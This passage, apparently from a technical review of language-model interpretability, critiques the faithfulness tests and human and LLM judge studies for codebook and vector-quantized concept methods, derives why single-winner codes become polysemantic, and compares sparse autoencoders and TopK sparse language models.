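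Because the frozen model doesn't use the codes, researchers need separate evidence that a code stands for something the model relies on. They call this property faithfulness. To test it, VQLC takes the last-layer vector a from which the model makes its prediction, and finds the code for it. The average of the encoded vectors that share this code is the concept vector v. The test then removes the part of a that lies along v:

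a_new = a − (a·v / ‖v‖²) v

In the running example, where a = (0.9, 0.5) and v = (0.7, 0.7), this gives (0.2, −0.2). If the model's confidence in its prediction changes a lot, the researchers conclude that the concept mattered.

They compared VQLC with k-means and with hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups. The tasks were to sort news stories by topic, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and to detect toxic comments. The table gives the average change in confidence, where higher is better:

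| Task | Model | VQLC | k-means | Hierarchical clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | BERT | 0.749 | 0.504 | 0.748 |
| News topics | RoBERTa | 0.726 | 0.718 | 0.722 |
| News topics | Llama | 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.026 |
| News topics | Qwen | 0.195 | 0.203 | 0.196 |
| Film reviews | BERT | 0.495 | 0.508 | 0.502 |
| Film reviews | RoBERTa | 0.493 | 0.499 | 0.484 |
| Film reviews | Llama | 0.060 | 0.023 | 0.041 |
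| Film reviews | Qwen | 0.090 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Toxic comments | BERT | 0.479 | 0.482 | 0.480 |
| Toxic comments | RoBERTa | 0.466 | 0.483 | 0.481 |
| Toxic comments | Llama | 0.123 | 0.050 | 0.080 |
| Toxic comments | Qwen | 0.168 | 0.157 | 0.167 |

VQLC comes first in seven settings and k-means in five. VQLC averages 0.03 higher than k-means, but about two thirds of this lead comes from one setting, BERT on news topics. VQLC's advantage is most consistent on Llama, where its scores are more than twice those of k-means, although the changes in confidence are small for every method. Which method comes first can also depend on VQLC's starting codes. Starting from random codes raised its score for Qwen on news topics from 0.195 to 0.226, which would have beaten k-means.

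The k-means baseline may also be at a disadvantage, because k-means fits its groups by Euclidean distance but the researchers assigned new vectors by cosine similarity, which may sometimes pick a different group.

A more basic problem is that a code can score high without having one meaning. The test removes a share of a's squared length equal to the squared cosine similarity between a and v, which is 92% in the example. Since v is an average of vectors similar to a, removing it can take away most of a, including information unrelated to the concept. In the extreme case, every vector would have its own code, and the test would remove the whole vector. This codebook would probably do very well on the test, but we would learn nothing general from its codes.

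The test of CLVQ-VAE works a little differently. The researchers trained a small classifier on the layer 8 vectors that represent whole texts. For each text, they found the word that mattered most for the prediction, removed the direction of that word's code from the text's vector, and ran the classifier again. Here a lower accuracy is better, because it suggests that the code mattered more:

| Direction removed | RoBERTa, film reviews | BERT, film reviews | RoBERTa, toxic comments | BERT, toxic comments |
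|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 82.5% | 91.3% | 89.8% |
| Random | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.3% | 90.0% |
| CLVQ-VAE code | 7.8% | 66.9% | 64.6% | 73.6% |
| Code from layer 8 alone | 9.5% | 74.3% | 88.9% | 81.8% |
| Hierarchical cluster | 62.7% | 77.6% | 56.3% | 75.8% |
| SAE with 2,048 units | 22.7% | 86.5% | 91.3% | 89.4% |
| SAE with 4,096 units | 87.1% | 87.1% | 91.3% | 89.3% |

CLVQ-VAE has the best score in three columns and hierarchical clustering has the best in one. But the 7.8% accuracy is hard to interpret as a loss of information. The reviews are either positive or negative, so a classifier with no information about them would be right about half the time. This one was nearly always wrong, so reversing its output would usually give the right answer. The projection seems to have moved the vectors across the classifier's boundary without removing the information.

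The SAE results are also erratic. On film reviews with RoBERTa, removing a direction from the smaller SAE lowers accuracy to 22.7%, while removing one from the larger SAE raises it to 87.1%. The random direction is a weak control because, in 768 dimensions, removing it takes away on average only about 0.1% of a vector's squared length. A stronger control would remove another direction equally close to the vector.

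This test doesn't seem to detect codes with several meanings. Accuracy on film reviews after removal was 7.7% with 50 codes and 7.8% with 400, even though different concepts often had to share a code when there were only 50. The researchers acknowledge that the measure is too coarse to pick up smaller changes in the method.

### What people and language models thought of the codes

CLVQ-VAE also reports a small study with 14 people and 19 film reviews. For each review, participants saw only a word cloud and guessed whether the model had classified the review as positive or negative. The word cloud showed all the words that had been matched in training with the code of the review's most important word.

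Participants guessed correctly 78.2% of the time for CLVQ-VAE and 54.1% for hierarchical clustering. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Participants were also more confident with CLVQ-VAE, at 8.4 out of 10 compared with 6.0, and agreed with one another more often. These accuracies correspond to 208 and 144 correct guesses out of 266, but each method's guesses covered only 19 word clouds. Since participants mostly agreed, the difference amounts to roughly five clouds.

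One of the clouds contained "fake", "parody", "imitation" and "ripped". The review praised an actor's imitation of Marlon Brando, but the model had classified it as negative, apparently because it associated imitation with criticism. This code has a fairly clear meaning and helps explain the mistake. But the study as a whole is a weaker test of whether a code stands for one thing, because a code that mixed praise for the acting with praise for the scenery would make it just as easy to guess "positive".

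Three language models judged explanations from VQLC, hierarchical clustering and k-means. They were given a text, the prediction of the model being explained and the explanations in random order, and ranked the explanations by how well they accounted for the prediction. Across 12 settings with 50 texts each, VQLC had the best average rank in eight, hierarchical clustering in three and k-means in one. K-means won its one setting, news topics with Llama, by a wide margin, but the judges also agreed least there. For Qwen on news topics, the three average ranks were nearly tied at 2.00, 2.05 and 2.07.

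The template for the judges' instructions includes a field for the name of each method. If the researchers filled in the real names, the judges could tell which explanation came from which method, and shuffling the order wouldn't have prevented this. The judges also rated relevance to a single prediction, so a code with several meanings could get a high rating if one of them fitted the text.

The paper's examples are mixed. For Qwen on news stories, one code collects the names of baseball players and another the names of football clubs. A third example comes from a technology story that the model had classified as business news. The researchers say its code is about corporate competition and consumer hardware, but the five sample stories are about an industrial company's credit outlook, Oracle's bid for a rival, a rise in the stock market, a telecoms company's settlement and a fall in profits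 at Krispy Kreme. "Company news" would be a better description, and whether that counts as one thing depends on how fine a distinction a person needs.

The word lists may look tidier than the codes are, because the researchers removed punctuation and common words such as "the" from them. A reader couldn't tell from a list if a code was often active on such words, as the code for fighting sometimes was in Tamkin and colleagues' model.

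### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* includes a comparison with SAEs that other researchers had already trained on newer Qwen and Gemma models. It uses them in two ways. The first groups tokens by their strongest SAE unit and removes the average activation vector of the group, which turns the SAE into a kind of single-winner codebook. The second sets the strongest unit, or the five strongest, to zero and rebuilds the activation vector from the rest. The scores are again changes in confidence:

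| Model and task | VQLC | Group average removed | Strongest unit set to zero | Five strongest set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, news topics | 0.444 | 0.338 | 0.030 | 0.207 |
| Qwen, film reviews | 0.296 | 0.058 | 0.043 | 0.062 |
| Qwen, toxic comments | 0.304 | 0.093 | 0.103 | 0.327 |
| Gemma, news topics | 0.180 | 0.021 | 0.197 | 0.229 |
| Gemma, film reviews | 0.029 | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.013 |
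| Gemma, toxic comments | 0.130 | 0.044 | 0.039 | 0.024 |

VQLC has the largest effect in four rows. SAE units have a larger effect for Qwen on toxic comments and for Gemma on news topics. The researchers also tried grouping tokens by the combination of their five strongest units. This beat VQLC for Gemma on film reviews, by 0.031 to 0.029, but produced 170,980 groups, compared with 399 for VQLC.

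These numbers don't show which method has the clearer units. If several features contribute to a prediction and each SAE unit stands for one of them, setting one unit to zero should have only a modest effect. A VQLC concept vector points in roughly the same direction as the whole activation vector, so removing it can take away several features at once. The researchers also trained VQLC on texts from each task, while the SAEs were made for general use. They present SAEs as complementary to VQLC, not as a direct competitor, because an SAE describes a vector as a combination of features and VQLC sorts whole vectors into groups.

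### The original network or a retrained one

Tamkin and colleagues retrained their models to work with codebooks, while CLVQ-VAE and VQLC are applied to unmodified models. This difference affects what we can conclude when a code clearly stands for one thing.

In a retrained model, the layers that follow a codebook receive only the codes from that site, so a person who understands every code there has accounted for everything in that output that can affect the prediction. A codebook beside a frozen model does not guarantee this.

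When codes trained only to reconstruct activation vectors replaced those vectors in Tamkin and colleagues' frozen Wikipedia model, its accuracy fell by 22 percentage points. A person reading the codes could not have told what they had missed. Errors build up over 24 layers, though, so a codebook in a single layer would probably do less damage.

Retraining has the opposite weakness, because the codes describe a new network. The network may have learned to separate features that it used to mix so that useful information could pass through the codebooks. This helps if the aim is to build a model that people can read. However, the codes can't reliably show why the original model misclassified a film review, because the retrained network might classify the review differently or make the same mistake for another reason.

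A network retrained with a codebook can be about as accurate as the original and still rely on different features. A closer check would compare the two networks' predictions on each input, especially their mistakes, and then test whether the features a code represents in the retrained network also affect the original's output.

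## Why can a code still mean several things when only one is active?

Bricken and colleagues found polysemantic neurons even in models with only one active unit, where superposition can't explain them. They attribute these neurons to the training loss, because a model often predicts better when a neuron represents several features ambiguously than when it represents one feature cleanly and the model ignores the others.

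### One neuron and four features

The example has four equally likely features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one is present at a time, and each is always followed by its own token. The model has a single neuron, which is either on or off, and predicts the next token from that neuron alone.

If the neuron is on only for A, the model can predict A with certainty whenever the neuron is on. When the neuron is off, three tokens remain possible, so the best the model can do is give each a probability of 1/3, for a loss of ln 3. This happens three quarters of the time, so the average loss is (3/4) ln 3 = 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, two tokens always remain possible and the loss is ln 2 = 0.69, so the polysemantic neuron gives better predictions.

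An inactive neuron also carries information, so this one-neuron model is equivalent to a codebook with two codes, "on" and "off". Two codes can't represent four features unless some features share a code. If the neuron turns on only for A, then B, C and D all share "off".

### Many states and many codes

The example extends to M equally likely states, each followed by its own token, and a codebook of C codes with one active at a time. If code i covers nᵢ states, the model has nᵢ tokens to choose from whenever that code is active, so

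loss = Σ (nᵢ/M) ln nᵢ

An even split, with M/C states per code, gives the lowest possible loss, ln(M/C). For 100 states and 10 codes, the options compare as follows:

| How the codes divide the states | Loss | Perplexity of code usage |
|---|---|---|
| One code covers all 100 | 4.61 | 1 |
| Nine codes cover one each, one covers 91 | 4.10 | 1.6 |
| Five codes cover one each, five cover 19 each | 2.80 | 6.1 |
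| Ten codes cover ten each | 2.30 | 10 |

The best codebook has no pure codes. Nine pure codes barely improve on having no codebook, because 91% of inputs are still assigned to the remaining code.

The last column shows why. In this setting the loss equals ln M minus the logarithm of the perplexity, so any drop in the loss comes entirely from more even code usage. A codebook can therefore score perfectly on the usual measures of collapse, with every code used equally often, even though every code is polysemantic.

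Real features differ in frequency, and a common one can get its own code. Suppose there are 100,000 states and, roughly as with words, the most common occurs twice as often as the second, three times as often as the third, and so on. With 10,000 codes, loss is lowest when about 2,000 of the most common states have a code each and the other 98,000 share the remaining 8,000 codes. About 68% of inputs would then activate a code with only one meaning, even though 80% of the codes would be polysemantic. Codes active in a random passage would therefore seem much more interpretable than codes drawn at random from the codebook.

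### When are there enough codes?

Once C reaches M, every state can have its own code, and sharing no longer lowers the loss. But separating the last few states lowers the loss only slightly. With 99 codes for 100 states, one pair has to share a code, which raises the loss by (2/100) ln 2 = 0.014.

Separating two states is worth nothing if they lead to the same predictions. Take two equally likely states that each have ten equally likely successors, s of them in common. If the two states share a code, the loss on those inputs rises by

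(1 − s/10) ln 2

This is 0.69 with no common successors, 0.35 with five and zero with ten. TokFSM states with similar next-token distributions tended to share codes, as this formula would lead us to expect. In ordinary text, two contexts that seem unrelated to a person can share a code without making predictions much worse if the same words tend to follow both.

The starting weights can also matter. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) cites a finding by Lecomte and colleagues that initial weights can make a neuron polysemantic by placing it near several concepts, even when the network has enough capacity. Similarly, a code that starts between two groups of activation vectors could end up being chosen for both, so even a large codebook may contain codes with several meanings.

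C is unlikely to equal M for language. Bricken and colleagues fitted SAEs of up to 131,072 units to a single layer of 512 neurons, and larger SAEs kept yielding more features and rarer ones. They took this as a sign that even a one-layer model had features they hadn't found. A single-winner codebook would need far more codes than that, because it needs one for each combination of features that occurs.

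Some things a model has to track don't form a fixed list. Suppose a text reports the tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. After ten tosses there are eleven possible counts of heads, each leading to a different prediction, and every further toss adds another. Some features in language models also form continuous shapes. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) cites Yedidia's earlier finding that the vectors GPT-2 learns for positions in a text lie on a helix. With fewer codes than positions, a codebook would have to divide the helix into arcs and give neighbouring positions the same code. Such a code would cover many values but still be easy to describe, so sharing a code doesn't always make it harder to interpret.

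An individual site may need to make far fewer distinctions than the whole network. An attention head that only retrieves a digit needs ten codes. However, Bricken and colleagues' argument also assumes that the prediction depends on a single unit. If another part of the network distinguishes A from B, a codebook can merge the two without raising the loss, even if it has enough codes to separate them. This applies to Tamkin and colleagues' models, where the residual stream and hundreds of other codebooks carry information past each site.

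### Squared error with one feature at a time

Bricken and colleagues limit their conclusion to cross-entropy, the −ln p loss used to train language models. They write that under mean squared error, monosemantic solutions may do as well as polysemantic ones, and may even do better for some distributions of feature importance. They rely on this when they train SAEs with a squared-error loss.

The codebook example supports the claim. Let each of the M equally likely states have an activation vector of length 1, at right angles to all the others. The best code for a group of n states is their mean, which lies at a squared distance of 1 − 1/n from each of them. A group therefore contributes a total error of n − 1, and C groups contribute M − C between them, however the states are divided. The mean squared error is always

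1 − C/M

With 100 states and 10 codes, the loss is 0.90 whether nine codes cover one state each and the tenth covers the other 91, or all ten cover ten states each. Cross-entropy gave a loss of 4.10 for the first codebook and 2.30 for the second.

If the states differ in frequency, the two losses can favour different codebooks. Suppose A, B, C and D occur 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, and there are two codes:

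| Division of the states | Cross-entropy | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A alone; B, C and D together | 0.607 | 0.367 |
| A and D together; B and C together | 0.587 | 0.400 |

Cross-entropy is lower when each code is active half the time, whereas squared error is lower when the most common state has its own code. In the second case, three states still share one code, but only that code is shared, so a reader could learn to expect it.

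The papers that Bricken and colleagues cite study networks without a single-winner rule, and they support a narrower claim. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained small networks to recover 512 rare features from 64 numbers. Networks with 1,024 neurons, trained at different learning rates, reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons, so the loss alone may not determine whether units are readable. In the cleanest network, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and four had a neuron that was nearly monosemantic. Starting the neurons with negative biases could steer training towards the clean solutions. The networks had twice as many neurons as features, so the result is little evidence of what happens when units are scarce.

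Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, examine scarcity directly. In their mathematical model, features compete for a limited number of dimensions. The lowest squared error comes from giving the most important features a dimension each, letting less important ones share, and ignoring the least important. How many share depends on kurtosis, a measure of how much a quantity's variation comes from rare, large values. When kurtosis is 3 or less, as it is for a bell curve, each feature gets a whole dimension or nothing. When it is higher, features share if their importance v lies in the range

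2λ/(kurtosis − 1) < v < λ

where λ is the importance above which a feature gets its own dimension. A feature that is present in 1% of inputs, with a random sign and a fixed size, has a kurtosis of 100. Features would then share if their importance was anywhere between 2% and 100% of λ. Most features of language are rare, so in this model squared error leads to a great deal of sharing.

### Squared error when features occur together

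The codebook calculation above also assumed that only one feature is present at a time. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, ICML 2026) drops this assumption and gets a different answer. It studies SAEs with a lower L0 than the data, meaning that on average fewer units are active than there are features present.

In a small test, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built activation vectors from five features. Each was present 40% of the time, so two were present on average. One feature, f₀, tended to occur together with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five directions. They then initialized an SAE with the correct directions and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The units for the other four features each picked up some of f₀'s direction. When f₀ was instead negatively correlated with the other features, these units picked up a negative amount of its direction. When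 there was no correlation, they picked up none.

A larger test used 50 features with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. Training recovered the features exactly when the SAE's L0 matched the true value, but at an L0 of 5, every unit was a mixture of features. This mixed SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE given the correct directions and also limited to an L0 of 5. Even a perfect training method would therefore not learn the correct features, because the mixed ones give a lower error. At an L0 of 1, the closest counterpart of a single-winner codebook, the trained units bore little resemblance to the true features.

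Raising L0 later in training didn't fully correct the units learned at a low L0. An SAE whose L0 rose gradually from 2 to 11 still had many incorrect units at the end, while one whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 learned the correct ones. If codebooks behave the same way, starting with k = 1 and increasing k later would be the wrong order.

### Why a mixed direction has a lower error

The theorem in the paper starts with two features, f₁ and f₂, whose directions have length 1 and are at right angles. Only one unit can be active, and it can have any strength. Suppose the unit for f₁ tilts slightly towards f₂:

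direction = (f₁ + εf₂) / √(1 + ε²)

When only f₁ is present, the tilt raises the squared error from 0 to ε²/(1 + ε²). When both features are present and this unit wins, the tilt lowers the error from 1 to (1 − ε)²/(1 + ε²). With ε = 0.1, the error on f₁ alone rises to 0.01, but the error on the pair drops to 0.80. For small ε, the increase is proportional to ε² and the decrease to ε, so some tilt lowers the average error whenever the features sometimes occur together.

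In the paper's numerical example, f₁ is present alone in 40% of inputs, both features are present in another 40%, and the remaining 20% contain neither. The correct direction, f₁, has an average error of 0.4, which is higher than the 0.154 for a mixture of 60% f₁ and 40% f₂, rescaled to length 1. A second theorem extends the argument to any number of features and any k. If some inputs contain more than k features, the correct set of directions isn't a local minimum of the squared error, so gradient descent will move away from it.

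The theorem is proved for SAEs without biases. Because feature strengths are positive, the proof always gives a tilt towards the other feature, even if the two rarely occur together. The experiments, however, found no tilt for uncorrelated features and a tilt away for negatively correlated ones. Biases probably explain the difference, because a bias can supply the average amount of f₂ on every input, leaving the unit for f₁ to correct for how far f₂ differs from that average when f₁ is present.

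An earlier experiment supports this explanation. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single unit on two features. When the features were independent, the unit learned f₁ cleanly, and the output bias learned f₂ at a strength of 0.2, the probability that f₂ was present. When f₂ occurred only together with f₁, the unit mixed the two, and its similarity to f₂ was about a quarter of its similarity to f₁.

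That experiment limited the number of units available, which corresponds to C, while *Sparse but Wrong* limits how many can be active, which corresponds to k. Chanin and colleagues also tested how width affects SAEs for Gemma-2-2b, a Google language model with about 2 billion parameters. They added 64 units to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how far the old units' directions shifted along the new ones. A shift suggests that the old units had been representing features that now had their own units. Shifts were largest in SAEs with 4,096 units or fewer and became much smaller as width increased, but even at 65,536 units they were larger than expected by chance.

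### Tests on Gemma-2-2b

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured mixing indirectly, by averaging the absolute cosine similarity between the directions of every pair of units. If many units include the same common feature, their directions become more alike and the average rises. In the test with 50 known features, the average was lowest at the true L0.

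Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained SAEs with 32,768 units and different values of L0 on Gemma-2-2b and the smaller Llama-3.2-1b. The average similarity rose sharply when L0 was low, which in Gemma's fifth layer meant below about 200. The SAEs for that layer also did best near this value on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks, in which a simple classifier could use only a few units. For the twelfth layer, they estimate that the right L0 is 200 to 250, whereas most published SAEs have an L0 below 100.

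This is good evidence that a very low L0 changes what the units represent, but the exact values are uncertain. The similarity curve for the fifth layer has a long, nearly flat stretch, and its lowest point is inside that stretch rather than at the bend near 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say the measure is better at ruling out a bad L0 than at finding the best one. Another possible explanation for the classification results is that an SAE with only ten active units leaves out most of the features in an input, so a classifier could do badly even if every unit were clean.

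### Do codebooks have the same problem?

A codebook with k = 1 also selects too few codes if several features are present at once. If the estimate of 200 is even roughly right for Gemma, a single code replacing the activation of one of its layers would have to represent about 200 features together. A single attention head may carry far fewer, so the mismatch is probably smaller in the models of Tamkin and colleagues.

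A code's direction can mix two features without making the code's meaning ambiguous. Suppose the activation vector is (1, 0) when only feature f₁ is present, (0, 1) when only f₂ is, and (1, 1) when both are, and that these three cases are equally common. With two codes, one of the best codebooks under squared error contains (1, 0.5) and (0, 1). The code (1, 0.5) includes half of f₂'s direction because f₂ is present in half of the inputs that activate it. But the code is active exactly when f₁ is present, so a person who reads it as "f₁ is present" is always right.

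The numerical example in *Sparse but Wrong* shows something similar. One of its two units represents f₂, but that unit never wins because f₂ never occurs alone. If it pointed towards f₁ + f₂ instead, each kind of non-empty input would have its own unit and the error would be zero. One unit would represent "f₁ without f₂" and the other "f₁ with f₂". These units would be perfectly reliable, but neither would represent f₂ in general. With enough units, a single-winner rule may therefore produce units for exact combinations of features.

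The SAE result also may not fully carry over to codebooks for other reasons. The theorem relies on the tilted unit responding more strongly when both features are present, which a code can't do. The SAEs were also trained on frozen activation vectors, while Tamkin and colleagues trained the whole network, which could learn to send fewer features through each site. The result therefore applies more directly to codebooks fitted to a frozen model than to theirs.

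The original argument about cross-entropy also applies to codebooks in a retrained language model, because the prediction loss trains their codes too. The squared-error term could reduce the incentive to share codes when features are mutually exclusive, but it can't remove the incentive from next-token prediction.

### Pure codes without a code for "red"

The two units for "f₁ without f₂" and "f₁ with f₂" raise the question of what monosemantic should mean. Suppose a network sees objects in three colours and four shapes, with all twelve combinations equally common. A single-winner codebook with twelve codes can give each combination its own code, so that every code is pure. But each of the four red shapes then has a separate code, and no code simply means "red".

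An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series about how neural networks work internally, distinguishes these pair codes from a representation with separate units for colours and shapes. It treats the two as using different sets of features. Pair codes have features such as (green, square), while the other representation has "green" and "square" as separate features and combines them to represent an object. The examples come from a 1989 paper by Thorpe on how neurons might represent coloured shapes.

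A layer with two codebooks can have the second kind of representation. One codebook has three codes, for the colours, and the other has four, for the shapes, with one winner in each:

| | One codebook of 12 codes | Codebooks of 3 and 4 codes |
|---|---|---|
| Codes stored | 12 | 7 |
| Codes active for a red square | 1 | 2 |
| Combinations that activate a given colour code | no colour codes | 4 |
| Codes to check for "is it red?" | 4 | 1 |
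| New codes needed for a fifth shape | 3 | 1 |

Either design can look like a failure under common measurements. The code for "red" is active for four of the twelve combinations, so it isn't pure if purity is defined over combinations. The code for "red square" is pure, but as a detector of red objects it has 100% precision and 25% recall. Similarly, in TokFSM, a code that is active for every state beginning with 5 fails a test of purity over whole states, although it represents one clear factor, the first digit.

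The similarity measure from *Sparse but Wrong* has this limitation too. Suppose the code for each colour-shape combination is the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction, and that all these directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The codes for a red square and a red circle then have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The average over all 66 pairs of codes is 0.23, whereas the average for the seven separate colour and shape directions would be zero. Units that each reliably detect one combination can therefore raise the average similarity, as can units that mix features in a confusing way.

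Pair codes also make it harder to handle combinations missing from the training data. If the network never saw a red triangle, a codebook of pairs has no code for it, so the network has to use another, such as the one for red squares. With separate codebooks, the network can use the codes for "red" and "triangle" that it learned from other objects. Anthropic's version of the essay calls this second kind of representation composition, as opposed to superposition, and argues that the two generalize very differently. It also describes a trade-off between them, although a network can use both.

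SAEs can learn pairs as well, even though several of their units may be active at once. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* investigates whether the sparsity penalty favours frequent combinations over the features that make them up. The usual penalty is proportional to the sum of the units' strengths. With directions of length 1, representing a red square as "red" plus "square" takes two units of strength 1, for a total of 2, while a single unit for red squares needs a strength of only √2, or about 1.41. A single-winner codebook doesn't allow the two-unit description at all.

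With two codebooks, a network can represent colour in one and shape in the other, but the prediction loss may not favour that solution. Any scheme that gives each of the twelve objects a different pair of codes preserves all the information. If we ignore the names of the codes, there are 12!/(3! × 4!) = 3,326,400 such schemes, and only one separates colour from shape. In most of the others, a code would cover an arbitrary set of objects, such as a red square, a blue circle and a green triangle. If later layers can decode any pair of codes, all these schemes allow equally good predictions on the objects seen in training. The scheme that separates colour from shape has an advantage only if something else favours it, such as a need for later layers to respond to all red objects in the same way.

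## Do several winners or several codebooks work better than one?

If a single code has to represent a red square, no code simply means "red". A layer with several winners can use one unit for the colour and another for the shape, and can pass on more information. But a person reading the layer has to follow more units at once, and those units may overlap.

### More winners divide an image into parts

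Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, trained networks to rebuild images from k active units and looked at how the units changed with k. The network computes a score for every unit, z = Wᵀx + b, where x is the image. It keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. It then rebuilds the image by adding up the winners' directions, each weighted by its score, whereas a code has no such weight.

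Makhzani and Frey used 1,000 units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With k = 100 active units per image, the units learned small local marks, and with k = 40 they learned longer strokes. With k = 10, each unit covered so much of the image that the units no longer divided a digit into parts. When fewer units represent an image, each has to account for more of it. A single winner would presumably learn something close to a whole digit, although Makhzani and Frey didn't report a run with k = 1.

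They then froze the units and trained a simple classifier on their outputs. It got 2.10% of the digits wrong with k = 10, 1.35% with k = 25 and 1.54% with k = 40, compared with 7.20% for a classifier trained on the raw pixels. On NORB, a set of photographs of toys, the best of three settings was k = 150 out of 4,000 units. The best k therefore depends on the data, and k can be too high as well as too low. A simple classifier can't do much with tiny marks because it has to combine too many of them.

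A low k also produced dead units. Early in training, the network assigned units to groups of images, much as k-means does, and then kept reinforcing those units. Makhzani and Frey avoided this by starting with k = 100 and lowering it gradually to 15 over the first half of training.

### Language models that keep 64 values per layer

*TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule inside a transformer. In all but the last two layers, the model keeps the 64 largest of the 1,024 or 2,048 numbers in its activation vector and sets the rest to zero. The winners are individual neurons rather than entries in a codebook, and they keep their values. The model begins training as an ordinary dense network, and the rule takes full effect over the first fifth of training. Makhzani and Frey's schedule also reduced the number of active units during training, and in the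 SAE experiments, lowering L0 during training worked while raising it didn't.

Takahashi and colleagues trained 8-layer models with 1,024 numbers per layer and different values of k. Perplexity here measures prediction, not code usage. It is the exponential of the prediction loss, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

| Values kept | Perplexity on held-out text |
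|---|---|
| 8 | 18.75 |
| 16 | 17.32 |
| 32 | 16.55 |
| 64 | 16.13 |
| 128 | 15.91 |
| 512 | 15.81 |
| All (ordinary model) | 14.67 |

Increasing the number of winners to k = 64 gives most of the benefit of extra winners. Even when the layer keeps half of the numbers, the model still performs worse than the ordinary one, so some of the gap may come from another part of the design, such as the nonlinear function that the layer applies to the winners.

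Widening the layers while keeping k at 64 helped more. An 8-layer model with 2,048 numbers per layer reached 12.32, and one with 4,096 reached 10.16, but doubling the width again brought no further gain. Adding layers helped the sparse model much less than the ordinary one. At a width of 2,048, going from 8 to 24 layers improved the ordinary model from 11.22 to 9.33, but the sparse model only from 12.32 to 11.63, which is still worse than the 8-layer ordinary model.

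The largest model scored 32.6% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, compared with 64.1% for the ordinary model. It scored 27.9% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a passage, compared with 37.5%. Random guessing would get about 25% on either. Takahashi and colleagues describe the largest model's benchmark scores as within a few points of the ordinary model's, which is true of some benchmarks but not these two.

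A neuron's selectivity can be measured by the entropy of its average activation over the vocabulary, with lower entropy meaning that the activation is concentrated on fewer tokens. The entropy was between 6 and 7 in the sparse layers and mostly between 8 and 9.5 in the ordinary model. If it was computed with natural logarithms, 6.5 corresponds to about 665 equally weighted tokens and 9 to about 8,100. The neurons in the sparse layers are more selective, but a typical one still isn't a detector for a single word.

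Part of this drop comes from removing small values. Suppose a neuron has an average activation of 10 for one word and 0.1 for each of 1,000 others. Its entropy is about 6.6. If the small values become zero, the entropy falls to zero, even though the same word still activates the neuron most. Removing the small values still matters, because later layers can no longer use them, but the lower entropy doesn't show that the network has learned cleaner features.

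Takahashi and colleagues also used a second entropy measure, based on word meaning. For each neuron, they took the tokens with the strongest average activations and computed how widely the similarities between those tokens' embeddings (the learned vectors that represent them) are spread. The sparse models scored 3.0 to 3.7 and the ordinary model 4.3 to 4.4. The researchers interpret the lower scores to mean that sparse neurons respond to more closely related words, but the score is also low if the words are all unrelated to about the same degree.

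One advantage of this design over separate codebooks is that a neuron can keep its meaning from layer to layer, because all the layers share the same positions in the vector. In one hand-picked example, neuron 894 responded selectively to "work" in nearly every layer by the end of training. With separate codebooks, codes that have the same number need not have related meanings.

### The winning codes may repeat one another

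When k is above 1, the codebook layer of Tamkin and colleagues ranks all the codes by their similarity to the same activation vector, without subtracting the first winner before choosing the second. The winners could therefore be near-duplicates that describe the strongest feature several times and miss a weaker one. This is an inference from the layer's design, not an experimental result.

Suppose the activation vector is (1, 0.5), where the first entry represents a strong feature and the second a weaker one. The codebook contains (1, 0), (0.98, −0.2) and (0, 1), whose cosine similarities to the vector are 0.89, 0.79 and 0.45. With k = 2, the layer selects the first two codes, which both represent the strong feature, and outputs their sum, (1.98, −0.2). If the layer instead subtracted (1, 0) from the vector before choosing again, (0, 0.5) would remain and the layer would select (0, 1). The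 output would then be (1, 1), and the squared error would drop from 1.45 to 0.25.

Training doesn't directly push such codes apart. The output is the sum of the winners, so the loss has the same gradient for each of them:

∂L/∂c₁ = ∂L/∂c₂ = ∂L/∂(c₁ + c₂)

Two codes that always win together receive identical updates, so the difference between them never changes. They act as a single code that takes up two of the k places. Eight active codes may therefore represent fewer than eight separate facts. The layers before the codebook train at the same time, so they could still learn to produce activation vectors that avoid the problem.

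If two winning codes each have a cosine similarity of s to the activation vector, their similarity to each other is at least 2s² − 1. At s = 0.95 this minimum is 0.81, so the codes are close to duplicates, but at s = 0.7 they can be at right angles. Measuring these similarities in a trained model would show how often the winners are near-duplicates.

Makhzani and Frey also rank their units once, and they prove when this is enough. Suppose x is an exact sum of k directions of length 1, with positive strengths from z₁ (the largest) down to z_k. Let μ be the largest absolute dot product between any two directions in the full list. The k highest scores then identify the correct units if

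kμ ≤ z_k / (2z₁)

The other k − 1 correct units can lower a correct unit's score by at most kμz₁, so it scores at least z_k − kμz₁. A wrong unit scores at most kμz₁. The condition keeps the two ranges from overlapping.

With k = 8 and equal strengths, the guarantee requires μ to be at most 1/16, or about 0.06. But by the Welch bound, any 10,000 directions in 64 dimensions include a pair with an absolute dot product of at least 0.12. A full attention codebook in Tamkin and colleagues' larger model is this size, so the guarantee can't cover it. The ranking may still often be right, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

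Makhzani and Frey started from a more thorough method that ranks the units repeatedly. It picks k units, solves for their best strengths, computes what they leave unexplained, and uses that to revise the choice. Their autoencoder ranks the units only once. They argue that one pass is enough because the network learns directions adapted to its data.

### A fixed list of nearly independent directions

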